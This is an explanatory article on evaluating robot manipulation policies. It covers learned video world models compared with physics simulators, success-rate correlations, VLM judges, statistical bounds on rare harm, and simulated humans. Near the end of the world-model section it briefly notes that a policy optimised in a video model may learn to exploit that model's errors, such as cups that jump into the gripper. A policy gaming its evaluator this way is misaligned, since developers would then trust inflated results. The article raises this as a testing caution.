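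The test on the robot body can't yet be used to rank these models, because it is too hard for all of them. The results with floating grippers are imprecise, since each model tried each workflow only once. Five successes in 16 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 59%. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about five hours and 54 million input tokens (pieces of text or image data) per workflow, so a smaller budget might well have lowered its score.

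Shorter tests separate the models better. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 49% of 80 individual steps when each began from a correctly prepared scene. In a full workflow, the model has to continue from its own earlier results, so loosely packed coffee grounds or a misplaced cup can spoil a later step.

The developers also compared simulation with reality on three short tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote the control programs, and the developers left them unchanged after tuning in simulation. The programs succeeded in 85.6% of real trials, and each task's real success rate was 8 to 13 points below its simulated one. This is fairly close agreement for liquid and soft materials, but none of the tasks involves the long chains of steps on which most models failed.

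## Can a learned video model replace the simulator?

Someone has to build every scene in a physics simulator and specify each object's shape, mass and friction. A learned world model instead learns from recorded video how camera images change when a robot moves, so a tester can start from a photograph of a kitchen and test a policy in that scene without modelling the towel on the rail or the milk in the jug. But generated video can have its own errors, such as a cup that fades out between two frames or ends up in a gripper that closed beside it.

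### A rollout made of generated video

Suppose a test starts from a photograph of a cup lying beside a sink. The policy outputs a chunk of actions, and the world model generates the frames that the cameras would record while the arm carries them out. The policy receives the newest frames and outputs its next chunk, and this repeats until time runs out. A person or a vision-language model (VLM) then watches the video and scores the attempt.

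Replacing the simulator requires an action-conditioned video model, which takes the robot's exact movements as input. An ordinary text-to-video generator won't work because a prompt such as "the robot puts the cup in the rack" already states the outcome that the test is supposed to determine.

Developers usually start from an existing video generator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used Google DeepMind's Veo 2, which generates video by starting from random noise and removing it in repeated passes. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it generates frames to match a given sequence of robot poses. It generates the overhead, side and two wrist views as tiles of a single picture, which helps keep them consistent.

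The movements fed into a video model can also have little effect on the video it generates. *GigaWorld-1* compares several ways of feeding them into the same generator and scores how closely the generated arm follows the recorded path. The score was 0.158 with no movement input and only 0.162 when the movements entered through cross-attention, the mechanism that usually connects a text prompt to the picture. It reached 0.353 when the movements were turned into images lined up with the camera views and attached to the video frames.

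The policy also needs the robot's joint positions, which a video doesn't contain. *RoboWorld* calculates them by adding up the policy's joint commands, then converts the result into a gripper position for the world model. This calculation doesn't account for collisions, so if the arm hits a counter, the calculated positions can put it somewhere the real arm couldn't reach.

### How errors build up

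The world model generates each new piece of video from its own earlier frames, so mistakes carry over. Suppose each chunk adds a position error of 1 millimetre and enlarges the existing error by 10%. After n chunks, the error is

error = 1 mm × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1

This error is 16 millimetres after 10 chunks and 16 centimetres after 30. A full episode in *GigaWorld-1* has 20 to 30 generated segments, and an error of a centimetre or two is enough to make a grasp miss.

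General-purpose video generators can get much worse within a minute of video. In the same study, the squared pixel error of Stable Video Diffusion grew about fivefold between the first and last eight seconds of a 40-second rollout. Other generators lost track of the camera position or changed one object into another. Adding a memory to the Wan 2.1 generator cut its squared error by more than half throughout the rollout. The memory permanently keeps the first frame, along with information from the recent and more distant past, so the model can still refer to the original cup.

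However, a video model must do more than keep the scene stable. People's ratings of how well generated rollouts matched real ones correlated negatively (−0.45) with an automatic measure of background consistency. A model that ignores every action and leaves the scene frozen scores well on that measure.

### Step forcing

During training, a video model normally learns to generate the next frame from real earlier frames. In a rollout, it has to work from its own frames, which contain flaws that the training recordings lacked. One remedy is to train the model on long videos that it has generated itself, but this is slow and can teach it incorrect physics. Suppose the generated gripper has drifted two centimetres to the left of the cup, while the recorded next frame shows the cup rising. Training on this pair would teach the model that a gripper can lift a cup without touching it.

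*RoboWorld* addresses both problems with a method called step forcing. The computer first mixes noise into each real frame x:

x_t = t × ε + (1 − t) × x

Here ε is random noise, and t runs from 0 for a clean frame to 1 for pure noise. The model then removes some of the noise in a single pass. The resulting frames are partly real and partly generated by the model, so they contain the kind of flaw that will appear in a rollout. They stay close to what happened because the model has taken only one step away from the recording. The model has to predict the real, clean frames from these imperfect ones.

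Training randomly skips the model's own clean-up pass on some steps and uses the noisy real frame directly. These anchor steps keep each action tied to its recorded effect. On the wrist camera, the hardest view, the distance between generated and real videos was 231 on a standard scale where lower is better. It rose to 259 without the clean-up pass and 294 without the anchor steps.

Step forcing reduces drift, but the video still breaks down at times. This happens mostly after the robot touches something, when an object may dissolve or change shape.

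### WorldGym's two opposite errors

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) made an early case for this kind of test in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, using a system later renamed WorldGym. They argued that a single model could in principle test any policy on any task, because the many tasks and policies all share one physical world. They trained their model on recordings from several kinds of robot and from the LIBERO simulator. To judge success, they gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, a sample of the generated frames.

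The researchers then ran OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, in both LIBERO and the world model, and repeated the test with random noise added to the policy's actions. Because LIBERO is itself a simulator, these results show how well the world model imitates a simulator, not a real robot.

| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 91% | 69% |
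| OpenVLA, Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 47% | 16% |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| More noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Strong noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The world model ranked the four suites correctly by difficulty and put the three noisy policies in the right order. But it underestimated the ordinary policy and greatly overestimated the noisy ones. Averaged over the four suites, ordinary OpenVLA succeeded in about 67% of rollouts in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. The slightly noisy version, which almost always failed in LIBERO, scored 50% in the world model. That score has a standard error of 15 points, so the noisy version's lead over the ordinary policy may be due to chance, but the world model clearly failed to reproduce the gap of nearly 60 points between them in LIBERO.

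The two errors probably have different causes. Some of the world model's training data came from OpenVLA itself, so it included movements like the policy's ordinary ones. A successful attempt could still look like a failure if the object vanished from the generated video partway through, as an orange did in one example. The noisy movements were unlike the training data, and Quevedo and colleagues suggest that this makes the model more likely to show a success that would not happen on the real robot.

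### Google DeepMind's test against real robots

The Veo study compared generated rollouts with more than 1,600 real trials. Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics VLA on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had spelling mistakes or were in Spanish. Each generated rollout started from the first images of a real trial and lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

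The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. The predictions were too low, as WorldGym's were for familiar behaviour.

The researchers also tested scenes unlike the training data (out-of-distribution scenes). They used an image-editing model to change the overhead photograph, for example by adding a soft toy or putting a coloured cloth on the table, and another version of Veo to generate the matching views for the other cameras. They then built the same scenes with real objects to check the predictions.

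For the version of the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the video model predicted that extra toys would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object most. The real robot showed the same pattern. Across the kinds of change, r was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, but these values are imprecise because there were so few kinds. The videos also suggested why the policy failed. When told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, it reached for a familiar banana.

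The team tested five versions of the policy in all the edited scenes. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly when the edits changed the background or added toys. Edits that added unfamiliar objects were less informative, because every version did badly with them. The team also used edited scenes to look for unsafe behaviour.

This is good evidence that a video model can be used to compare related policies on short pick-and-place tasks, but much weaker evidence about other policies and tasks. All eight versions came from one family, and eight seconds is too short for many household tasks. Choromanski and colleagues also report that the model has trouble with contact and small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

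### A small model for a few tasks

A video model can be useful without being as large as Veo. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 600 short recordings per real task, which took one person around six hours to collect. In the recordings, a person moved objects around freely instead of repeating a correct demonstration. The researchers also added a little noise to the earlier frames during training to make the models more robust to their own errors. The simulator runs at 15 frames per second on one consumer GPU and stays stable for more than ten minutes.

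Researchers tested four types of policy, at several stages of training, on pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope, placing a mug and sweeping up small pieces. Each policy ran from the same 20 starting arrangements in the video model and on the real robot. Scores in the video model correlated strongly with scores on the real robot for all four tasks, but were slightly too high on three.

All the starting arrangements fell within the range of the video model's training data. A laboratory could therefore use this method to compare checkpoints on a task it has already recorded. For a new kitchen, it would have to collect new recordings and check the correlation again.

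### RoboWorld's ranking and Ctrl-World's

*RoboWorld* covers a much wider range of scenes. Its video model was trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from the same robot setup that RoboArena uses. The researchers started the model from the first camera images of RoboArena's real trials and ran eight policies in it, with each rollout lasting 30 seconds. The 4,186 rollouts took 100 hours of computing on H100 GPUs, or about a minute and a half each. The resulting scores correlated with RoboArena's real-world leaderboard at r = 0.989.

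Chance can't plausibly explain an r this high with eight policies. But the scoring system makes the physics matter less than one might expect. The judge gives 0 to 5 points:

| Points | What the video shows |
|---|---|
| 5 | The task succeeds |
| 4 | The robot handles the right object but doesn't finish, or the video breaks down while it does so |
| 3 | The video breaks down as the robot touches the object |
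| 2 | The robot approaches the object but doesn't touch it |
| 1 | The video breaks down during the approach |
| 0 | Anything else |

A policy that reaches for the right cup can therefore earn three or four points even if the cup dissolves in the gripper. This sensibly avoids blaming a policy for the video model's faults, but the ranking may then depend largely on which policies choose and reach the right object, and less on how well they grip it. Simple success rates gave a lower but still high r of 0.901.

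Ctrl-World, another action-conditioned video model, did worse when Jain and colleagues compared it with PolaRiS. It generated unrealistic object behaviour and misranked the policies.

Image quality probably explains little of the difference. *RoboWorld* compared 20-second videos from the two models and measured their similarity to real footage as 0.704 for Ctrl-World at its slowest setting and 0.713 for its own model, where 1 would be identical. The range of scenes is a more likely cause. PolaRiS has six scenes with one task each, whereas RoboWorld averaged more than 500 rollouts per policy over RoboArena's varied tasks, and its correlation rose with more rollouts. If blocks often merge in the generated video, the error can determine the ranking on a stacking task but will have little effect on an average over hundreds of tasks. RoboWorld's partial credit for a broken video may also help.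 Nobody has yet separated these causes by running both models on the same episodes with the same judge.

*RoboWorld* also tests policies in scenes that would be hard to reach with a real robot, using an image editor to turn ordinary starting images into mine tunnels, spacecraft and disaster sites. Scores in these scenes correlated strongly (r = 0.970) with RoboArena's leaderboard, which comes from ordinary rooms. No robot ran in a mine tunnel, so the result shows that the edited backgrounds barely changed the ranking, but not that the ranking would be right in a real mine.

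### What a VLM judge adds to the error

A generated cup has no stored position that a program could check, so someone or something has to watch the video. If a judge accepts a share a of true successes and a share b of failures, a policy with true success rate p will receive a score of

measured rate = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. Policies with true success rates of 20% and 60% will then score 34% and 62%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. The ranking stays correct as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both policies. But, as with *AutoEval*'s success classifier, the judge may accept one policy's failures more often than another's. Suppose it still accepts 90% of successes, but accepts 30% of policy A's failures and only 10% of policy B's. If A's true rate is 45% and B's is 50%, A will score 57% and B will score 50%,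 which reverses their order.

In a check of about 100 rollouts, the GPT-4o judge in *RoboWorld* gave scores roughly one point higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 5, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. The ranking of policies stayed similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge (r = 0.944), so the leniency seems to affect the policies fairly evenly. The choice of camera mattered more. The rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.862 when the judge also used the wrist view to decide on success, because that view contains the most errors.

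Training a judge helps but does not solve the problem. *GigaWorld-1* fine-tuned a vision-language model on human ratings of whether a generated rollout matched the real one. On more than 5,000 videos, the model agreed with the human rating 87.8% of the time. Its kappa was 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The judge was within one level of the human rating 99.2% of the time, but being one level off can mean being wrong about whether the video predicted the real result. On the four-level scale, 2 means a poor video with the right outcome, and 1 means a good video with the wrong outcome.

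### Do policies fail for the same reasons?

A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly but misrepresent how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot collecting cloth. In the reference run, the robot picks up the cloth and drops it, while in the generated run it tries to pick up the basket. Both attempts fail, but a developer who saw only the generated one would work on the policy's understanding of instructions instead of its grip.

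Zhang and colleagues divided failures into planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. They then calculated

type error = ½ × (|difference in planning failures| + |difference in execution failures|)

where each difference is between the reference and the world model, as a share of all rollouts. If a policy has 10% planning failures and 40% execution failures in the reference, but 35% and 15% in the world model, its success rate is 50% in both. The type error is 25 percentage points.

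The main experiment compared seven world models with the RoboTwin simulator, using five policies on 20 tasks and 50 reference rollouts for each combination. The figures therefore measure agreement with a physics simulator, not with real robots. The researchers also reran the simulator from the same scenes to see how much results vary by chance.

| Measure | Second simulator run | Seven world models |
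|---|---|---|
| Type error | 6.1 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points |
| Correlation of success rates | 0.94 | −0.31 to 0.60 |
| Correlation of where failures happen | 0.90 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

Even the model with the highest correlation for success rates, 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stage at which policies fail. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator rollouts and failed at the first placement in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, those shares were 6% and 46%. A developer relying on DreamDojo would try to improve placement when the main problem was grasping.

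The correlations of success rates are far below RoboWorld's 0.989, partly because the comparison is harder. Zhang and colleagues compared five policies within each task and averaged the results, whereas RoboWorld pooled hundreds of rollouts across tasks before comparing policies. Also, three of the five policies were versions of π0.5 that differed only in the amount of training data. Ctrl-World did poorly here too, with a correlation of 0.17.

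### Missing the point where a policy breaks down

A tester also wants to know how far conditions can change before a policy stops working. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized objects in RoboTwin to find pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 points. They then ran the same policies under 60 such pairs in each world model.

In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the change in success rate. One policy succeeded every time with a bottle turned to −60 degrees and never at −80 degrees. Two world models showed its success rate falling by 20 points, one showed no change, and four showed an improvement. Across all the pairs, the best world model for each kind of change identified the harder condition 69% of the time for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size.

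The choice of pairs affects the 95.2% figure, because every pair has a large drop and even a model whose errors went equally in both directions would understate many of them. The test also can't show how often a world model predicts a drop where there is none. But understating a real drop is the more dangerous mistake. A tester who trusted these models would think the policy could handle a bottle at almost any angle.

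### Why world models imagine success

Most recordings for robot learning are successful demonstrations, because developers collect them to teach a policy what to do and often discard the rest. A video model trained on them sees many cups rise when a gripper closes and very few slip out. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe the resulting prediction roughly as a product:

P(video | scene, actions) ∝ P_prior(video | scene) × P_residual(video | scene, actions)

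The first factor is what usually happens in such a scene, and the second is the effect of these particular actions. Suppose 98% of the recorded grasps lift the cup, which gives odds of 49 to 1. If the model lowers those odds tenfold for a weak grip, they are still about 5 to 1, and most generated videos will show the cup rising. A real grip that weak might fail every time, but the recordings contain too few weak grips for the model to learn this.

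Yang and colleagues call this optimism bias and measure it as the share of rollouts that show success when the actions should cause failure. They take a movement that works and change it in one of six ways, such as making the gripper squeeze too lightly, let go early or tilt too far. The starting image stays the same, so the model can infer only from the changed movement that the attempt should fail.

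All 12 model configurations tested showed optimism bias. Larger models were not reliably better at following actions, and realistic images were a poor guide to whether a model followed them. The size of the bias is less certain. For a model called Happy Horse, one of four in a pilot study, the paper's text gives a rate of 62.1%, while its table gives 35.7%. Some of the models take written instructions instead of motor commands, so a robot policy could not control them directly.

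The *GigaWorld-1* paper tested policies on four tasks, including folding boxes and pouring fries, both on a real robot and in several video models. Here too, the models from a public competition often overestimated success, while the GigaWorld-1 model came closer to the real rates. The paper's headline improvement of 14.9% is in the average of six automatic measures of video quality, not in the accuracy of its success rates.

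An obvious remedy is to train on failures as well. About half of the recordings in GigaWorld-1's benchmark come from policies that sometimes failed, which may be one reason for its better estimates. But GigaWorld-1 also has a memory and a more direct way of feeding in movements, so the improvement can't be attributed to the failures alone. Wang and colleagues' free-form recordings were not limited to successful demonstrations either, and their simulator was still slightly optimistic on three tasks. More serious failures are also harder to record, so a laboratory that can drop a plastic cup a thousand times will still have few recordings of a robot shattering a glass.

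### Where video models are useful now

The evidence supports using a video model to narrow a list of policies. A developer with ten checkpoints of a pick-and-place policy could run all ten in a model already checked on similar policies and scenes, then test the best two or three on the real robot. A mistake at this stage could leave the developer with a somewhat worse policy, but the developer still makes the final choice from the real trials.

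A video model can also suggest what to test next. If the policy fails in a scene edited to include a blue tablecloth, a tester can put a blue cloth on a real table within minutes. The real trial is necessary because the failure may occur only in the video or have a different cause. Finding no failures in the video is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the model can show the policy succeeding where it would fail on a real robot.

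The predicted success rates are not yet accurate enough for a buyer to know how often a robot will put the cup in the rack. They were too low in the Veo study and too high for WorldGym's noisy policies, so no single correction would fix both. Paired real trials could correct the average for a particular policy, as they can with a physics simulator. But this approach would reduce the number of real trials needed only if the video model also predicted which scenes were harder for that policy.

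Wang and colleagues found that some policies trained only on demonstrations recorded in their simulator did about as well as policies trained on real demonstrations. As with a physics simulator, though, developers should not test a policy in the same video model they optimised it in, because the policy may have learned to exploit the model's errors, such as cups that jump into the gripper.

For now, a video model can supplement a physics simulator but not replace it. It can show a towel or a cluttered kitchen without anyone building a simulated version, so it is useful for trying out many scenes quickly. A physics simulator stores the position of every object and the force at every contact, so a program can check whether the cup is in the rack and how hard the gripper squeezed it. A generated video may show an intact cup, but it contains no measurement of the force on it.

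## Why are dangerous edge cases harder to test than ordinary success?

A policy that drops one cup in five will show it within an hour of trials. A policy that spills boiling water on someone once in 10,000 tasks could pass every trial its developers can afford. The argument that such events are much harder to test has four steps:

1. Dangerous events are rare, so ordinary trials seldom contain one.
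2. Staging them on purpose can injure people or destroy equipment.
3. Simulators avoid that risk, but researchers have checked them least where damage occurs.
4. Checking them there would take matched real trials of dangerous events, which nobody can safely run.

The argument is strong for injuries to people. It is much weaker for toppled cups, which a laboratory can afford to see many times.

### How many trials without a failure?

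Let p be the chance of harm in one trial. If trials are independent, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

The statistical rule of three implies that it takes about 30,000 trials without harm to show, with 95% confidence, that a policy does harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of nonstop work for one robot. If one trial does cause harm, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

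An accident rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks is not especially strict, since a household robot that does 100 tasks a day would have an accident every 100 days on average. One accident in ten years would mean a rate of 1 in 365,000, and showing that takes about 1.1 million trials without a failure, or 36,500 hours.

A hundred robots could finish the 1,000 hours in less than a day, so a large company could manage the labour. But the bound applies only to the policy and conditions tested. Retraining can introduce a new fault, so the old trials are evidence about the new version only as far as it behaves like the old one. Moving the robot to different kitchens also weakens the evidence.

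Frequent harm is much easier to detect than rare harm. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports real trials of a robot with a safety shield, a separate program that overrides commands likely to cause a collision. The robot collided in 27.8% of episodes without the shield and in none of the 18 episodes with it. This is fairly good evidence that the shield helps, but it is still compatible with a true collision rate of 15% with the shield.

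### The same calculation for cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

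That is the best case, with no deaths. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years to record that many. More common events need far less driving. About 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show an injury rate no higher than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

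Much of the evidence has since come from cars already in service. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 220 million miles. By September 2026 the total had reached 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Waymo had to decide that the cars were safe enough for passengers before it had these data.

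Even this record depends on the setting. The American insurers' institute IIHS studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

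### Success and harm are different outcomes

Robot developers cannot avoid the problem by treating a high success rate as a sign of safety. A robot can complete its task while carrying a knife a centimetre from someone's hand, or fail harmlessly by closing its gripper on empty air. In the trials of the safety shield, the robot succeeded in 61.1% of episodes both with and without the shield, so developers could not have detected the collisions from the success rate alone.

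The unsafe successes that Fan and colleagues found on LIBERO were even more common in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa. Depending on the policy, 38% to 56% of successful rollouts broke at least one safety limit. Among five policies tested on the same scenes, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of safe rollouts stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Success is still some indication of safety, since 58% of failed rollouts across all the benchmarks in the study broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones.

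A test for harm therefore has to record it directly. Current benchmarks do this in several ways:

- **Contact force.** Fan and colleagues set a limit of 200 newtons, and grade severity from 0 at the limit to 1 at 400 newtons. A contact of 201 newtons then scores almost nothing, while one of 500 scores 1.
- **Drops and toppling.** *PACT* (2026) counts a rollout as unsafe if an object falls, tilts past 60 degrees while the gripper isn't holding it, or takes a poke from the fingers.
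- **Collisions.** *RoboPRO* (2026) counts contact with furniture and other objects, and found collision rates of 9% to 15% even in uncluttered scenes.
- **Spills.** Balaji and colleagues include liquid on a laptop, or on another object that should stay dry, in their damage score.

Speed near people matters at least as much, but a test can measure it only if the scene contains people or realistic stand-ins for them.

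### A benchmark built around safety rules

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated household tasks with separate rules for success and safety. Some rules forbid an event throughout the rollout, such as any object toppling. Others require steps in a certain order, such as closing a jar before lifting it. A program checks the rules at every simulation step and lets the rollout continue after a violation.

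Two fine-tuned policies, π0 and π0.5, succeeded in 32.0% and 31.8% of rollouts, but π0 broke a safety rule in 23.8% and π0.5 in 17.5%. Policies without fine-tuning looked safe in 78% to 83% of rollouts, but largely through inaction. In at least half of those safe rollouts, the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues separate the two effects:

violation rate = share of rollouts with contact × violation rate in those rollouts

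Fine-tuning the small policy SmolVLA raised the rate at which the robot handled objects from 33.0% to 88.7%, and lowered the rate of violations when it did so from 51.2% to 42.1%. The overall violation rate still rose from about 17% to 37%, because the robot handled objects so much more often.

### No violations in simulation, 53 on the real robot

Peng and colleagues also ran three of the fine-tuned policies on a real arm, in scenes that roughly matched two of the simulated ones. The robot had to take an object from among crowded tableware in one task, and open a drawer and keep its path clear in the other. For the altered scenes, they recoloured the target or moved the objects. The table gives the number of unsafe rollouts out of 90 in each setting.

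| Setting | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tableware, original scene | 0 | 4 |
| Tableware, altered scene | 0 | 53 |
| Drawer, original scene | 27 | 29 |
| Drawer, altered scene | 19 | 37 |

Across the twelve combinations of policy and setting, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for success and 0.09 for violations. With only twelve points, the second figure is imprecise, and the true correlation could be moderate. The tableware results are stronger evidence of a mismatch. In the full benchmark, four fine-tuned policies had no violations in 3,300 simulated tableware rollouts. If those rollouts were independent, the rule of three would put the simulated violation rate below 1 in 1,000, but the real robot broke a rule in more than half of its altered-scene rollouts.

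The real scenes only approximated the simulated ones, and an operator judged safety instead of the automatic checker. Stricter judging could explain part of the gap between 53 violations and none, but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

Simulated force readings can also be unreliable. In *Alpha* (2026), which uses the Bullet physics engine, ordinary grasps register 2,000 to 2,600 newtons, about the weight of 200 kilograms or more. The benchmark therefore counts only contacts above 3,000 newtons as violent collisions. Under the 200-newton limit that Fan and colleagues use in MuJoCo, every ordinary grasp in *Alpha* would be a violation. MuJoCo also tends to soften brief impacts, which matters because most of the force violations on LIBERO lasted a single control step.

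False contacts also inflate collision counts, because many simulators compute contact from simplified shapes that extend beyond an object's visible surface. *VLPSA* (2026) counted a recorded collision as genuine if the visible surfaces overlapped or an obstacle moved. For a policy without a safety filter, 89% of the recorded collisions were genuine. With the filter, which prevented many genuine collisions, only 41% were. False contacts thus make up a larger share of the count as a policy becomes safer.

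Some navigation simulators let a robot that hits a wall slide along it. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) points out that a program that detects collisions by checking whether the robot has stopped will miss these contacts.

Testers can correct a simulated success rate with paired real trials, but this doesn't work for rare harm. If no harm occurs in 50 real trials, the tester can't tell which simulated accidents would also happen in reality. The best weight for the simulated results is then zero, so the tester has to bound the harm rate from the real trials alone. By the rule of three, 50 trials without harm give a 95% upper bound of about 3/50, or 6%.

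However, paired data on minor harm are available. Peng and colleagues recorded 123 unsafe outcomes in 360 real rollouts and could use them to improve the simulator. The fourth step of the argument therefore applies mainly to injuries, fires and expensive breakages. For these, the simulator must also model the physics of damage, which most robotics engines leave out.

### Props, sacrificial objects and low speed

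Researchers can safely stage some dangerous situations by using a replica of whatever could be harmed. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes two unsafe behaviors that researchers first found in generated video. In one, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand beside it. In the other, it was told to close a laptop and shut it while a pair of scissors was still inside. The team repeated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

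A trial with a few props can prove that a fault exists but can't show how often it would cause harm. A rubber hand doesn't pull away, as a person's might, or reach for a block at the same moment as the robot. An old laptop is a better substitute because it breaks much like a new one, though each laptop can be broken only once.

Testers can also slow the robot down. The energy of a moving arm is

E = ½ × m × v²

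so halving the speed reduces the energy to a quarter. If the robot will always move that slowly in use, the test is fair. Otherwise it can hide faults, because coffee that stays in a slow cup may slop out of a fast one, and a person has more time to avoid a slow arm.

### Testing the safety component separately

Airbags can be tested without waiting for fatal crashes. According to Kalra and Paddock, car makers measure an airbag's inflation time and capacity at different temperatures and in different kinds of impact, and also run crash tests in the laboratory. This works because an airbag is fairly simple and its operating conditions are well defined. The same is true of a robot's emergency stop or force limiter, but not of a policy that has to work in any kitchen.

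Testing a policy and its safety shield separately can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks, and the shield misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those movements. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Establishing each bound with 95% confidence takes about 300 faultless trials, compared with 30,000 for the whole system, but the confidence that both bounds hold is only about 90%.

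The assumption that the policy and the shield fail independently is weak. If both rely on the same camera and steam hides a hand from it, they will fail together. The shield in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* has its own laser sensor for obstacles. When the robot's position tracking gave a wrong reading, the robot lost its way but still avoided obstacles. This kind of shield guards only against collisions, so it would not stop a robot from putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove.

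### What near misses can add

Near misses are more common than accidents, so testers can estimate their rate sooner. Suppose a gripper passes within 5 centimetres of someone's hand in 1% of tasks, and 1 in 100 of these near misses causes an injury. Injuries then occur in 1 in 10,000 tasks. A test of 3,000 tasks would contain about 30 near misses, enough to estimate their rate to within roughly a third.

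Testers can't measure how many near misses lead to injury unless injuries occur. They also can't safely borrow that ratio from another system. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Its injury crashes are therefore about a third as likely to be serious (6% ÷ 18%), and a forecast based on the human ratio would have predicted about three times as many serious crashes as occurred. For a robot, a borrowed ratio could instead underestimate the harm, because a faster policy might have fewer near misses but hit harder.

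Human intervention also hides the outcome. Kalra and Paddock explain that when a safety driver takes over, developers analyse afterwards what the car would have done. The same uncertainty arises when an operator stops a robot arm. Developers usually need a simulation to resolve it, and the simulation may be unreliable for the same dangerous event. Near misses still help developers find faults and notice when a new version has become worse.

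### When cutting the power is not safe

Most of these partial answers assume that the robot can stop safely. An arm bolted to a counter can usually brake and hold still, so engineers can test its emergency stop as a separate component, but a humanoid that loses power falls over.

Suppose a humanoid 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid pole. Its head reaches the floor at

v = √(3 × g × L) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

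where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. Bending the knees would reduce this speed, but the motors would need power to control the movement. A safe stop may therefore depend on the same motors, sensors and software whose failure made it necessary.

Limiting a humanoid robot's speed can make it more dangerous. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that a robot about to fall has to swing a leg forward very quickly, and that the energy of such movements is hazardous. A slower robot might be safer while it stays upright but unable to catch itself when it trips.

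Tests of falling are also hard to repeat. A safety harness protects the robot but changes how it falls. Without one, each fall can bend a joint or loosen a gear, so the next trial tests a slightly different machine. The tests would have to cover falls on stairs, while holding a hot pan and towards a child. Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base, which can stay upright when the power goes off.

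## How can people be simulated to test a robot's safety around them?

Unlike objects, people move on their own. They may reach for the same cup as the robot, step back into its path or fail to notice it. To test a policy around people in simulation, developers need two separate models, and an error in either can make a dangerous robot look safe. A behaviour model determines how the simulated person moves, and an injury model estimates what a contact would do to a body.

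### Replayed movements

The simplest simulated person is an avatar, an animated body that replays recorded human movement. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) puts avatars into simulated homes with a robot. An avatar walks by repeating one recorded walking cycle along the shortest route to its next destination, and turns by rotating its whole body on the spot. To pick something up, it moves through stored reaching poses, and the software attaches the object to its hand. In one task, a robot had to find a walking avatar and follow it one to two metres away, and about half the episodes ended in a collision.

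*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses motion-capture clips to animate a human avatar in 37 simulated manipulation tasks. The avatar may show the robot what to do, complete part of the job, take hold of an object the robot needs, or work nearby on something else. Some of these actions start when the robot's gripper gets close, but the avatar doesn't keep adjusting to the robot as a person would. It makes mistakes only if someone scripts them. Shrinking the avatar to a child's size would do little to test safety around children, because a small body replaying adult movements won't grab at the gripper as a toddler might.

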